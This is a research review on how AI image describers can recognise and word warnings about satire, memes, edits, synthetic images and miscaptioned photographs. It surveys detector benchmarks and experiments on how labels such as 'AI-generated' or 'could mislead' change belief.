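A well-known synthetic image from 2023 showed Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. Its maker told BuzzFeed News that he thought it would be funny, and he had posted it in online groups for AI art, where everyone expected invented pictures. Other people then shared it on Twitter without that context, and many viewers believed it was real. The image was more a joke than satire, but satire also loses the cues that mark it as invented when people share it elsewhere.

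A plain description would be "Pope Francis walks outdoors in a long white puffer jacket". The picture had some visible clues, such as a badly formed hand, but the original post was the clearest evidence. AMMeBa treats a satirical picture reposted without its context mainly as a context manipulation, even if someone created it by editing pixels. This seems right, because the edit was the same in both posts and misled people only when they no longer knew it was a joke.

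A screenshot may also cut off the account's name and the laughing comments below. Sharing can add layers too. For example, AMMeBa includes a screenshot of a Facebook post of a photograph of a screen. The EU's lighter duty for satire depends on the audience being able to recognise the joke, which becomes less likely with every such copy.

A description can remove the remaining cues because it tends to report who is in the picture and what they are doing, while the joke may be in how the picture looks. During the war, Iran produced propaganda videos that showed Donald Trump and others as blocky, Lego-like figures, according to WTOP News. Nobody watching would mistake the figures for real footage, but "Donald Trump sits at a desk" could accurately describe a frame and would sound like news. The same thing happens when a describer reports a minister crying but leaves out the baby's body, or mentions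 a giant fish without saying that it is larger than the boat. The first sentence of a description should therefore mention any exaggeration, crude joins or impossible sizes, even when the rest is short.

Some jokes contain no such cues. AMMeBa includes "Tourist Guy", a 1997 photograph of a man on top of the World Trade Center. The photograph's owner later added an aeroplane approaching behind him as a joke, and the image circulated as a real photograph after the attacks of September 2001. No description of the pixels could have identified it as a joke, because the listener would have needed to know who made it.

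### Recognising the toddler

Memes are easier to identify than most jokes because people reuse the same pictures with new words. Gleason, Pavel and colleagues (2019), in *Making Memes Accessible*, built a system that relies on this repetition. Someone describes a base picture, such as the toddler with a clenched fist known as "Success Kid", once and leaves gaps for the words. When a new image arrives, the system checks whether it is a meme, finds the matching template, reads the words and puts them in the gaps. Carnegie Mellon University's *Making Memes Accessible for People With Visual Impairments* gives an example of the resulting description, in which the toddler has a smug face and the text is about being bad all year but still getting presents from Santa.

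To find the template, the system scores the new picture *X* against each stored picture *Y*:

$$S(X,Y)=0.15\,M(X,Y)-0.85\,C(X,Y)$$

*M* measures how similar the two are in brightness, contrast and structure, and *C* measures how far their colours differ across five regions. The system chooses the template with the highest score, but if that score is too low, it reads out only the words. With 137 templates and 385 popular memes, it chose correctly 92% of the time, compared with 79% for structure alone and 78% for colour alone. It made errors in about 22% of the words it read.

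The system can fail when a new meme resembles an old template but means something else. Modern image describers can recognise many templates without a stored list, though they may make similar mistakes with obscure ones. A stored template is also useful because it is effectively an original. If somebody pasted a politician's face onto the toddler, a describer could compare the edited image with the template and report the change.

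Gleason and colleagues tested three versions with ten blind or low-vision Twitter users: the words alone, the words with a description of the picture, and an audio version with background sounds. Eight of the ten preferred the description. Participants correctly explained the joke format 57% of the time with the words alone, 63% with the description and 70% with audio, but ten people are too few to rank the versions. One participant was confused about why a bear was saying the words, because the description mentioned the bear but didn't explain that it was a stock character who confesses things.

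The researchers concluded that a description should cover the character, the action, the facial expression, the source of the picture and anything notable in the background. These details are useful for describing satire too, since the joke often depends on the expression and the source.

### Naming a joke without explaining it

The case for telling users that a picture is a joke is strongest when they might otherwise believe it. Explaining the joke also helps people who don't know the conventions. Gleason and colleagues cite a study in which people unfamiliar with memes understood them best when annotations spelled out the implied meaning. But they also repeat an old objection that explaining a joke ruins it.

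In *MemeBuddy*, Bhansali, Ashok and Lee (2026) tested three ways of describing memes with 14 blind participants, who each heard two memes in each version. Participants gave 26 correct answers out of 28 (93%) when a single narrator described everything and explained the joke, 25 (89%) when two commentators worked out the joke in conversation, and 23 (82%) when a commentator talked to a character from the meme.

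Participants nevertheless liked the two commentators best. They often found the narrator too explicit, and one complained that there was "nothing left to figure out". This gives some support to the objection to explaining jokes, but the commentators explained them too, in a conversation designed to end with a summary of the punchline. Listeners seem to have enjoyed the chance to work out the joke first. The second voice may also have helped, but the study didn't test it separately.

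A describer can usually satisfy both sides by naming the joke and leaving the explanation for a follow-up question. "A meme of a toddler with a clenched fist and a smug face", followed by the meme's text, lets listeners get the joke. The version with a talking character is a poor model for political pictures. In one example, the character introduces herself as the actress Anna Kendrick, and doing the same with a minister would attribute invented words to a real politician.

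The study's memes were self-contained and excluded politically sensitive material, so we can learn little from it about satire that people mistake for news. A wrong guess does more harm there, because a describer that calls a malicious fake "satire" is telling the listener not to worry. It can safely use the word when the page identifies a satirical source. Otherwise it can report what it sees, such as a head that clearly doesn't fit the body. When someone has reposted the joke under a serious caption, the listener needs a flag, even if that ruins the joke. Experiments on satire labels give some idea of whether such a warning works.

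## How well software can tell one kind of edit from another

Software now recognises some kinds of edit fairly well, such as replaced backgrounds, if it was trained on pictures made in a similar way. It is much worse at finding small changes, and it wrongly flags many ordinary photographs as edited. It can't detect a false caption by examining the pixels, because the caption doesn't change them.

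### Noise, compression and generator traces

Older forensic methods look for inconsistencies within a picture. Every camera sensor leaves a faint, fixed pattern of noise, and saving a picture as a JPEG rounds off its detail in small square blocks. If someone pastes in a figure from another photograph, the noise or rounding in that area may not match the rest. Newer detectors learn such patterns from many examples.

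Image generators leave a different kind of trace. Most of them build a picture in compressed form and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. As Pandey (2026) explains in *Déjà VAE*, a generated picture has already been through this decoder, so compressing and rebuilding it again changes it very little. A real photograph changes more. Pandey scores a picture *v* with

$$s(v)=-\log\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(v),\phi(R(v)))\bigr)$$

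where *R(v)* is the rebuilt copy, *φ* turns a picture into a list of numbers that summarises it, and cos measures how similar the two lists are. The higher the score, the less the picture changed and the more likely it is that software generated it.

This trace is specific to one exact decoder. With the right decoder, the method caught 94–100% of images from four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion, with the false alarm rate set at 5% of real photographs. With a nearly identical version of the decoder, it caught only 7–42%. A describer rarely has information about which generator to test for, and it can't run a decoder that a company keeps private.

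A watermark reader checks for a hidden pattern that a generator adds on purpose, such as the OpenAI watermark in the picture of Melania Trump and Caitlyn Jenner. A watermark is much stronger evidence than a statistical trace, but like an edit record, it may identify the tool without showing how much of the image the tool changed.

*Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection* (2026) proposes a watermark that stores a summary of the picture's content, which software could later recover and compare with what the picture shows. In tests, the recovered summaries had an average similarity to the originals of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match, but the summary for one ordinary picture scored only 0.51. Errors that large could easily hide a small edit. The watermark also helps only if someone adds it before the edit.

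### Small edits and large ones

For *Semi-Truths* (2024), Pal, Kruk and colleagues made about 1.47 million AI-edited versions of 27,600 real photographs of streets, rooms, faces and other scenes. They varied how much of the picture each edit covered and how much it changed the content. They used a language model to generate small, medium or large changes in meaning, and an image generator to make the edits. They ran six existing detectors, with their default settings, on 87,000 of the pictures.

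| Detector | Edited pictures flagged | Real photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UniversalFakeDetect | 87% | 66% |
| DE-FAKE | 71% | 48% |
| CrossEfficientViT | 30% | 37% |
| CNNSpot, DIRE and DINOv2 | About 0% | About 0% |

Three detectors labeled nearly every image real. CrossEfficientViT did worse than guessing, because it flagged real photographs more often than edited ones. UniversalFakeDetect caught the most edits, but only by flagging two thirds of the real photographs too.

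The effect of an edit's size on detection varied by detector and by how size was measured. UniversalFakeDetect did better when an edit covered more of the picture, but worse when one measure of the change in content was higher. CrossEfficientViT did better when the edited area was smaller, and DE-FAKE did about equally well throughout. UniversalFakeDetect flagged 97% of the pictures with an added earring, while CrossEfficientViT flagged 7%. A describer therefore shouldn't treat a high detector score as a sign that an edit is serious.

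These detectors are now old, but the problem with small edits has persisted. *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* (2026) found that smaller edits were harder to detect. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), which included local edits, found that existing detectors did worse on pictures from two recent generators, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2.

Some detectors may find an edit only because the result looks strange. To test this, *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) provides 47,747 sets of three pictures: an original photograph, a version with a plausible replacement and a version with an absurd one, both made with the same editing tool. A detector that finds every absurd edit can have a good average score and still miss many plausible ones, which people who want to deceive others will usually choose.

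### Detecting the edit or the processing

A detector can react to the processing that comes with an edit instead of the edit itself. Uluirmak and Kurban (2026) tested this in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, using 2,485 photographs, each with a clear main subject. They pasted the subject into another photograph, generated a new background, or added or removed a background object. They also made control versions by running photographs through the same software without changing the content. Some controls went through a generator's autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds a picture, and came out looking the same.

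B-Free, a detector of AI-generated images, flagged 94% of these autoencoder controls but only 35% of the untouched photographs. It usually scored the controls as more artificial than photographs in which AI had added or removed an object. A describer that relied on B-Free could warn about a holiday photo that someone had run through an AI enhancer but miss that a minister had been erased from a photo of a contract signing.

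*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Its edits typically cover only about 4% of the picture, so a detector that reacts to traces across the whole picture isn't finding the edit itself.

None of the seven detectors that Uluirmak and Kurban tested was accurate enough to use without further training. At the settings that best balanced detection and false alarms, they caught 21–67% of the manipulated pictures and wrongly flagged 7–29% of the authentic ones. A detector called Mesorch did much better after training on similar pictures. It caught 88% of manipulations, with these false alarm rates:

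| Authentic picture | Wrongly flagged by Mesorch after training |
|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 5.5% |
| Background resized and put back | 5.4% |
| Colours adjusted by AI | 5.4% |
| Passed through an autoencoder | 7.2% |

A detector with the right training can largely ignore routine processing. But the test did not include commercial editing apps, so these rates may not apply to a beauty filter or a phone's AI zoom.

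Mesorch's accuracy also varied by kind of edit. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen manipulated picture higher than a randomly chosen authentic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Measured against the matching controls, Mesorch's AUC was 0.99 for composites of two photographs and 0.97 for backgrounds from a generator included in its training, but 0.84 for backgrounds from FLUX.1 Fill, a generator not included in its training. For objects added or removed, its AUC was 0.78, which rose to 0.86 when it was also trained to classify the controls as authentic.

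Before further training, the detectors that mark the altered area of an image often marked the wrong area. They had learned from pictures with pasted-in objects, so when someone replaced a background, they marked the real person in front of it. A user who hears "the woman may have been added" would then doubt the woman and assume the background was real.

### Sorting pictures into four kinds

Most detectors only label images "real" or "fake", which is too crude for a describer that has to choose between flagging an edit and mentioning it neutrally. *Beyond Real or Fake* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that sorts pictures into camera photographs, AI-retouched photographs, photographs with altered content and fully synthetic images. One part of the system looks for traces of the camera, and another represents the scene's content. Retouching should disturb the camera traces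 but leave the content mostly unchanged. The researchers, some of them at Google, argue that evidence of retouching doesn't show that the picture's information is false.

The test used 3,200 pictures, 800 of each kind. The system's F1 score for each kind combines the share of those pictures that it found with the share of its answers for that kind that were right. A perfect score is 1. The system scored 0.96 for retouched photographs, 0.93 for synthetic images, 0.90 for altered content and 0.84 for camera photographs.

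The score for retouching is probably too high. All the retouched pictures came from one collection, made with one AI tool that changed blur, colour temperature or apparent focal length, so the system may have partly learned to recognise the tool. None of the pictures had beauty filters or slimmed waists. On VISION, a set of camera photographs not used in training, the system had the worst error score of the 11 methods compared. Li and colleagues also acknowledge looking at the main test pictures during development.

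Its four categories would still be useful to a describer. It could usually mention retouching neutrally and investigate altered content further.

### False alarms on ordinary photographs

A detector's false alarm rate depends heavily on the fakes its makers used to set the threshold. In *LAION-Mobile*, Von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested 12 detectors on up to 9,115 real smartphone photographs. Several detectors wrongly flagged at most 11% of the photographs when their thresholds were based on an older type of generated image, but 17–91% when the thresholds were based on modern AI images. One of them, UnivFD, went from 0.2% to 39.1%.

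The detectors kept their false alarm rates low but missed most modern fakes. In a separate test on a modern collection, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the AI images when the false alarm rate was limited to 5%, and the best AUC was 0.62.

AI processing in phone cameras might explain some of the false alarms. *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper on what counts as a "real" image, reported that most detectors were less accurate on RAW iPhone pictures. But only 0.03% of the photographs in von Stryk and Keuper's collection came from phones released in 2021 or later, and many came from phones with no AI processing. Their results show that detectors raise false alarms on phone photographs, but not how much the newest cameras contribute to them.

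Blur and noise reduction can cause false alarms too. Passing a picture through an autoencoder smooths it slightly, so a detector may learn to treat smooth pictures as fake. Pandey prevented this by including blurred real photographs in the training data. Without them, the false alarm rate on degraded photographs rose to 13–40%. A describer whose detector lacked such training could easily mistake a soft-focus portrait for an AI picture.

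Recompression mostly causes detectors to miss generated images. When such images were resized and saved again as JPEGs, or slightly blurred, the share that Pandey's trained detectors caught fell by 19–27 percentage points. Sharing often changes pictures in these ways, so a describer may have little left to detect by the time a picture reaches a user.

Benchmark scores can also reflect accidents in how the pictures were collected. Pandey found that every real image in a popular test set, Chameleon, was 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images was. A program could get nearly every answer right by checking only the width. File format is another clue, and *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) tests detectors on pictures whose format no longer reveals the answer.

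### Asking a vision-language model

Most new describers run on vision-language models, which can write about a picture and also answer a direct question about whether it is real. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 19 models four labelled examples each, then asked them to judge 66 real portraits and 132 AI versions of those portraits. The table shows four of the models, with rates calculated from the published accuracy and bias figures.

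| Model | AI portraits recognised | Real portraits called AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% at telling real portraits from AI ones, with both kinds weighted equally, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for people in their sixties. It would also suit an image describer better than Claude Fable 5, which mislabeled nearly a quarter of real portraits as AI, because most users would soon tire of such false alarms.

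When the researchers changed the labelled examples, the models changed their verdict at least once on about a quarter of the pictures, although some of this was random variation between runs. The models' stated reasons tended to match their verdicts whether or not the verdicts were right, so a remark such as "the skin looks unnaturally smooth" may add little evidence that the verdict is right.

All the AI portraits came from two generators in July 2025, and none was a real photograph with one altered detail. Local edits seem to be harder to identify. Li and colleagues showed four older models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 families an original and a possibly changed version side by side. When the content had changed, the models named the changed object only 21–54% of the time. Newer models are probably better, but a describer usually doesn't have the original for comparison.

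Training a model specifically for this job seems to help. In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for recognising authentic pictures and for drawing a box around the altered area in edited ones, with larger rewards for boxes closer to the true area. On four test sets, their model was more accurate than the specialised detectors they compared it with. But it had trained on other pictures from the same four collections, and half the test pictures were edited, so we don't know how well it would do on an ordinary feed.

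### What models mention without being asked

In all these tests, the researchers asked the models to look for fakes or edits. No one seems to have published how often a model mentions that a picture looks edited or synthetic when a user only asks for a description. This is a serious gap, because people who can't see the picture may have no reason to ask.

Describers probably detect edits less often when asked only for a description than when asked directly about editing. *REVEAL* (2025) found that vision-language models detected forgeries much better with structured instructions than with basic ones, so detection depends heavily on the request. Instagram's alt text for the AI influencer in the subway station described her without mentioning AI, but one example can't establish a rate. Developers could measure the rate by giving a describer the same pictures twice, once with a request for a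 description and once with a direct question about editing. They should also include untouched photographs to count false alarms.

### Comparing a picture with its caption

Software needs evidence from outside the pixels to detect a miscaptioned photograph. NewsCLIPpings, a well-known dataset by Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), tests whether software can tell if a caption and a picture belong together. According to *E-FreeM2* (2025), the original captioned pictures come from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and The Washington Post. A program creates the false pairs by replacing the picture with a similar one from an unrelated event. The usual test set has 7,264 examples, balanced between true and false pairs.

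COSMOS, by Aneja, Bregler and Nießner (2021), compares two captions for the same picture. If both captions refer to the same person or object but conflict, at least one probably puts the picture in a false context. To use this method on a post, a describer first has to find an earlier use of the picture and the caption it had then.

A high score on NewsCLIPpings wouldn't show that a system could catch the old flood photograph. The program that swaps the pictures may leave visible contradictions, such as the wrong politician or city, but a person who lies about a flood can choose a photograph that fits the caption.

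Newer projects give more weight to outside evidence. *NewsRECON* (2026) retrieves news articles to supply a picture's missing context, and *EviScene* (2026) treats a picture's factual accuracy as a broader question than whether AI made it. *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (2025) puts genuine pictures with misleading text in a separate category from manipulated pictures.

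What a describer can do depends on whether it has the caption and whether it can search:

- With a caption but no search, it can report visible conflicts, such as a Singapore hotel under a caption about Kenya. It can't catch a false date if the picture fits the caption.
- With search but no caption, it can report that the same photograph appeared online three years ago. That is useful even if nobody has told the describer what the post claims.
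- With neither, it can only describe clues such as shop signs, uniforms and weather. If the user asks whether the flood happened last night, it should answer that the picture can't show this.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence, because the photograph may be new or the search may have missed earlier copies.

### Predicting what an edit implies

Detecting an edit doesn't show whether it matters. *Edited Media Understanding Frames* (2020) made judging this a task for software. A model receives an original picture and an edited version, then answers five kinds of questions: why someone might have made the edit, what it could lead to, how it might mislead people as news, how it could change public opinion of a person shown, and how that person might feel. Questions about feelings made up 32% of the total, while those about misleading news, the most relevant to an image describer, made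 up only 9%.

Li and colleagues later tried a narrower version of the problem, passing a model's account of the changes in a picture to a program with fixed rules. The program rejected changes to people's biometric features and edits that added, removed or replaced people or other sensitive subjects. Human reviewers had rejected 35 of 400 pairs of pictures. When GPT-4o wrote the account, with extra evidence from the forensic system, the program rejected 33 of those 35 and wrongly rejected five others.

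This suggests that clear rules can turn a description of an edit into a sensible decision. But the researchers invented the rules for the test, and the model could see the original image. Rules about people would also probably fail to flag the house listing photo with its power lines removed, so a describer would need different rules for different kinds of pages.

### Signals and accuracy by kind of edit

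The accuracy figures below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the kinds of edit by difficulty. Where no one has measured what causes false alarms, the last column gives the most likely cause.

| Kind of edit | Usable signal | Latest measured accuracy | Main cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or blur changed by AI | Edit record; disturbed camera traces | F1 of 0.96 for one AI tool (Li and colleagues) | Ordinary camera processing |
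| Beauty filter or body reshaping | Edit record; smooth skin; bent background lines | No figure from the tests above | Soft focus, noise reduction or makeup |
| Cropping | A wider copy; a caption naming someone who isn't visible | No figure from the tests above | Harmless crops |
| Object added or removed | Local noise or generator traces | AUC of 0.78, or 0.86 with extra training on controls (Uluirmak and Kurban) | AI processing of the whole picture |
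| Background replaced by AI | Generator traces behind the subject | AUC of 0.97 for a familiar generator, 0.84 for FLUX.1 Fill (Uluirmak and Kurban) | AI processing of the whole picture |
| Composite of two photographs | Mismatched noise, compression or edges | AUC of 0.99 after training on similar composites (Uluirmak and Kurban) | Lack of training on similar pictures |
| Satirical image or meme | Source page; known template; crude joins | 92% of popular memes matched to the right template in 2019 | A new picture that resembles an old template |
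| Synthetic image | Watermark; generator traces; a vision-language model's judgement | Best model recognised 87% of AI portraits, with 2% false alarms (Kim and colleagues) | A bias towards answering "AI"; poorly set thresholds |
| Miscaptioned photograph | Conflict with the caption; earlier copies online | No reliable figure for real cases; NewsCLIPpings uses artificial mismatches | Archive pictures used honestly as illustrations |

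## Experiments on how warnings change belief

A describer could correctly detect a misleading picture and still word its warning in a way that leaves the listener with false beliefs. Researchers have tested warnings mainly on headlines and social media posts that people view on a screen. A warning usually lowers belief in the item that carries it, but it can also change what people think of the items around it.

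### Headlines without a warning

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 24 news headlines, half of them false, laid out as Facebook posts with pictures. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. Everyone rated the headlines' accuracy, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

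False headlines averaged 0.220 in the group that saw no warnings. In the group that saw warnings, false headlines averaged 0.187 if they carried a warning and 0.229 if they didn't. True headlines averaged 0.542 in that group, compared with 0.530 in the group that saw no warnings. These differences are all small, but the increase for false headlines without a warning was about a third as large as the decrease for those with one. Of the participants whom the researchers asked, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified the headlines without a warning.

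This inference can be reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks that a headline has a probability *p* of being true and a probability *c* of having been checked. If fact-checkers never make mistakes and warn about every false headline they check, then

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{no warning})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-c)}$$

With *p* and *c* both at 50%, a headline without a warning has a 67% chance of being true. If fact-checkers also mark the true headlines they check, an unmarked headline must be unchecked, and its chance of being true returns to 50%. Pennycook and colleagues' full model allows for mistakes by fact-checkers and leads to the same conclusion.

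They tested this with 1,568 people who were willing to share political content, asking whether they would consider sharing each headline. Participants who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. A second group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, and would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped ones. When a third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most true headlines, the increased willingness to share unstamped headlines disappeared and slightly reversed.

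Participants knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, so they had some reason to trust the unstamped ones. A describer's users could easily trust unflagged pictures in the same way, but with much less reason, because software rarely checks whether a caption gives the right date. The "TRUE" stamp is also hard to copy, since a describer would have to verify a picture before marking it true.

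### AI labels on true headlines

The "disputed" warning was about whether a claim was true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested labels that were only about who or what had written a headline. In the first experiment, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines with pictures. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and ChatGPT had written half of the true ones and half of the false ones.

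An AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of AI-written headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, and the effect was similar for true and false headlines. Human-written headlines also lost credibility when the researchers labelled them as AI-generated. Labelling false headlines as false had more than three times the effect, so participants didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, showed why the AI label had this effect. The label had no detectable effect on belief or sharing among participants who were told that "AI-generated" meant AI had polished a journalist's text or written a first draft. It did have an effect on those told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and about the same effect on those given no explanation. People apparently assume that AI did everything unless told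 otherwise.

That assumption helps explain why photographers objected so strongly to Meta's "Made with AI" label on lightly edited pictures. It also suggests that a describer should say what AI did, if it has that information. "AI removed a small spot from the sky" would probably reduce a genuine photograph's credibility less than "AI-edited image" would, although the experiment tested headlines, not photographs.

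Results from experiments with longer texts are less consistent. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of British adults read an article about a policy proposal. The AI label made the article seem less accurate and the policy less interesting, but it didn't significantly change support for the policy. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested written messages on 1,601 Americans and found that labels didn't make them less persuasive. The Debrief reported on an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less so. Results for text are a weak guide to pictures, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, while a picture of an explosion is evidence only if a camera recorded it.

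### "Made with AI" or "could mislead"

The most useful experiments for a describer distinguish process labels, which describe how a picture was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. This is close to the difference between a neutral mention and a flag. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of label on Americans who each saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading.

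Participants first said how likely they were to share the post or interact with it in other ways, then did an unrelated task, and then rated their belief in the post's claim. The researchers measured changes in units of standard deviation (SD), which reflects how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 SD moves a typical participant from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile.

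In the first experiment, run in October 2023 with 3,223 people, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. "False" lowered it by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The difference between "AI-generated" and "False" could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, run in December 2023, 4,356 people saw either no label or a label with a description of how the image was produced, a warning that it "could mislead people", or both. The description was either "generated using artificial intelligence" or "edited or digitally altered".

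| Wording of the label | Belief in the claim | Credibility of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Generated using AI (average effect) | −0.18 SD | −0.23 SD |
| Edited or digitally altered (average effect) | −0.12 SD | −0.24 SD |
| Could mislead people (average effect) | −0.14 SD | −0.11 SD |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead | −0.34 SD | −0.38 SD |
| Edited or altered, and could mislead | −0.28 SD | −0.39 SD |

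Each part's average effect includes labels with and without the other part. The combined labels did well, but neither part increased the other's effect. A bare warning that an image could mislead reduced the image's credibility less than a statement about how it was made. People probably find a warning easier to accept when it comes with a reason.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found even less difference between the two kinds of label. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of which contained images made or altered with AI. Participants judged whether each event had really happened. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label "AI-generated" lowered their ratings by 0.091 and "Misleading" by 0.093. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two labels, because "Misleading" appeared above small print that also identified the content as AI-generated.

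Even a neutral mention that AI made or altered a picture leads people to doubt what the picture shows. That doubt is useful for the airport explosion from the morning feed, but not for a real street scene from which someone has erased a lamp post. Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading images, so we can't tell from their results how much credibility an honest picture would lose.

In both experiments, the label "AI-generated" had no significant effect on whether participants wanted to look for more information. In the second, "edited or digitally altered" made them less interested in doing so. A describer should therefore put the important part of a warning in its first description, not assume that users will ask for it. Longer labels may not make people more likely to investigate. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people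 saw AI images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. They found the detailed labels more transparent but engaged with the pictures about as much whichever label they saw.

### Pictures without a label

Misinformation researchers saw early on that the implied truth effect might also apply to pictures. In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, First Draft asked whether labeling some media would imply that the rest was unmanipulated. Several experiments have now tested this.

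In the German experiment, only three of the six AI images were labelled, so the researchers could compare ratings of the unlabelled images with ratings by people who saw no labels. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with political news posts and 11,044 participants in total. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) ran two online experiments with political images in *It Works When It Works*. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 people judge news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*.

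| Experiment | Effect on labelled items | Effect on unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi (headlines with pictures) | True and false headlines seemed less accurate | No significant change |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues (images) | AI images seemed less authentic | Pictures seemed slightly more authentic |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (news posts with images) | AI images seemed less authentic, and people believed true claims less | Content seemed more authentic |
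| Sanderson and colleagues (images) | People saw less human involvement but didn't change their view of what was true | Almost no overall change |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues (news posts with images) | People believed both false and true claims less | People believed false claims with human-made images more |

The increase in the German experiment was about a fifth as large as the direct effect of a label. It was clearest for real photographs, at 0.024 on the scale from 0 to 1. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, which could be due to chance. The side effect would be partly beneficial if labels mostly made people trust genuine photographs more, but Pawelczyk and colleagues had too few participants to determine whether they did.

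Sanderson and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the results differ. They found that labels had two opposite effects, which nearly cancelled out. Seeing a labelled AI image made people more inclined to think later unlabelled ones were authentic, but it also made them more sceptical in general. Either effect could easily outweigh the other with different pictures, labels or participants.

The result from Höltervennhoff and colleagues matters most for describers. A false claim beside a human-made image is often a miscaptioned photograph, such as an old flood picture presented as new. An AI label would be incorrect on that picture. If users have learned to expect a notice when something is wrong, its absence makes the false date more believable. A describer that warned only about AI could therefore make its users more likely to believe one of the most common kinds of visual misinformation.

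### Labels on partly edited pictures

The experiments above provide little evidence about pictures with one changed detail. Wittenberg and colleagues tested the words "edited or digitally altered", but on AI-generated images. Pawelczyk and colleagues included one clearer case, a photograph in which someone had replaced the words "Free Palestine" on Greta Thunberg's sign with an insult to Israel. They note that the change could have been ordinary photo editing, so "Misleading" may have been a better label than "AI-generated". One such picture among 12 is not enough to measure the difference.

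For an older experiment on edited news images, *This photograph has been altered*, Shen, Kasra and O'Brien (2021) designed a label that rated how far an image had been manipulated. They tested the label, called the Picture-O-Meter, on 2,440 people and found that it made manipulated images less credible. This is encouraging for a describer that can detect a serious edit, but the experiment didn't test whether the label would unfairly discredit a photograph with trivial edits.

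No experiment described here compared general warnings with warnings that name the changed part, so advice to name it rests on the headline experiment by Altay and Gilardi and on common sense. Testing that advice would need two versions of the same street scene, one with a lamp post removed and one with a pistol added. Participants would read or hear "AI edited this picture", "AI removed a lamp post" or "someone has added a pistol", and then say what they thought had happened in the street. A good warning would lower belief in the pistol without lowering belief in the rest of the scene.

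### Disclaimers on retouched bodies

Psychologists have tested retouching labels for longer than AI labels because several countries adopted or considered laws requiring labels on retouched images. They mostly tested whether a label would stop women from comparing themselves with an altered body and feeling worse about their own, and found that it generally doesn't.

In *Labelling fashion magazine advertisements*, Tiggemann and Brown (2018) showed 340 female students 15 fashion adverts with thin models, either without a label or with one of four kinds. One label stated that the image had been digitally altered, another warned that such images might make women feel bad about themselves, a third stated that the model was underweight, and the last was a picture of a paintbrush. Body dissatisfaction rose after the adverts, and none of the labels reduced it. The warning about feeling bad and the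 label about the model's weight made the students compare themselves with the model more.

In *Social media is not real life*, Fardouly and Holland (2018) tested disclaimers on social media pictures with 164 women. The disclaimers didn't protect the women's body image or mood, but they did make the women think less well of the person in the pictures. Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers (2020) also found little support for labels as protection in their systematic review and meta-analysis, *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image*.

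Viewers may know that a picture is retouched and still compare themselves with the body in it, so a describer shouldn't justify mentioning a beauty filter as a way to protect its users' self-image. A better reason is that some retouching misleads customers, as in the gym advert.

These trials also used pictures that participants could see. A spoken description mentions only some features of a body, so it may prompt less comparison than the picture would. But a remark such as "her waist looks digitally slimmed" could prompt more comparison by drawing attention to a waist the listener hadn't been thinking about. The more pointed labels in the fashion adverts did harm, which is a reason for restraint with such remarks, especially about a friend's selfie.

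### Labels for satire

Satire labels have worked better. In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods*, Garrett and Poulsen (2019) tested three flags on inaccurate political posts: disputed by fact-checkers, disputed by other users, and published by a self-described source of humour. In their first experiment, with 218 people, the humour flag worked best, reducing belief and willingness to share, particularly among people already inclined to believe the post. The researchers found no evidence that the other flags helped. A second experiment, with 610 people, showed the same pattern.

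Participants also reacted less defensively to the humour flag. Readers who like a story can argue with a fact-checker who disputes it, but they have little to argue about when its publisher admits it was joking. They can also accept that a story is a joke without admitting that anyone tried to deceive them.

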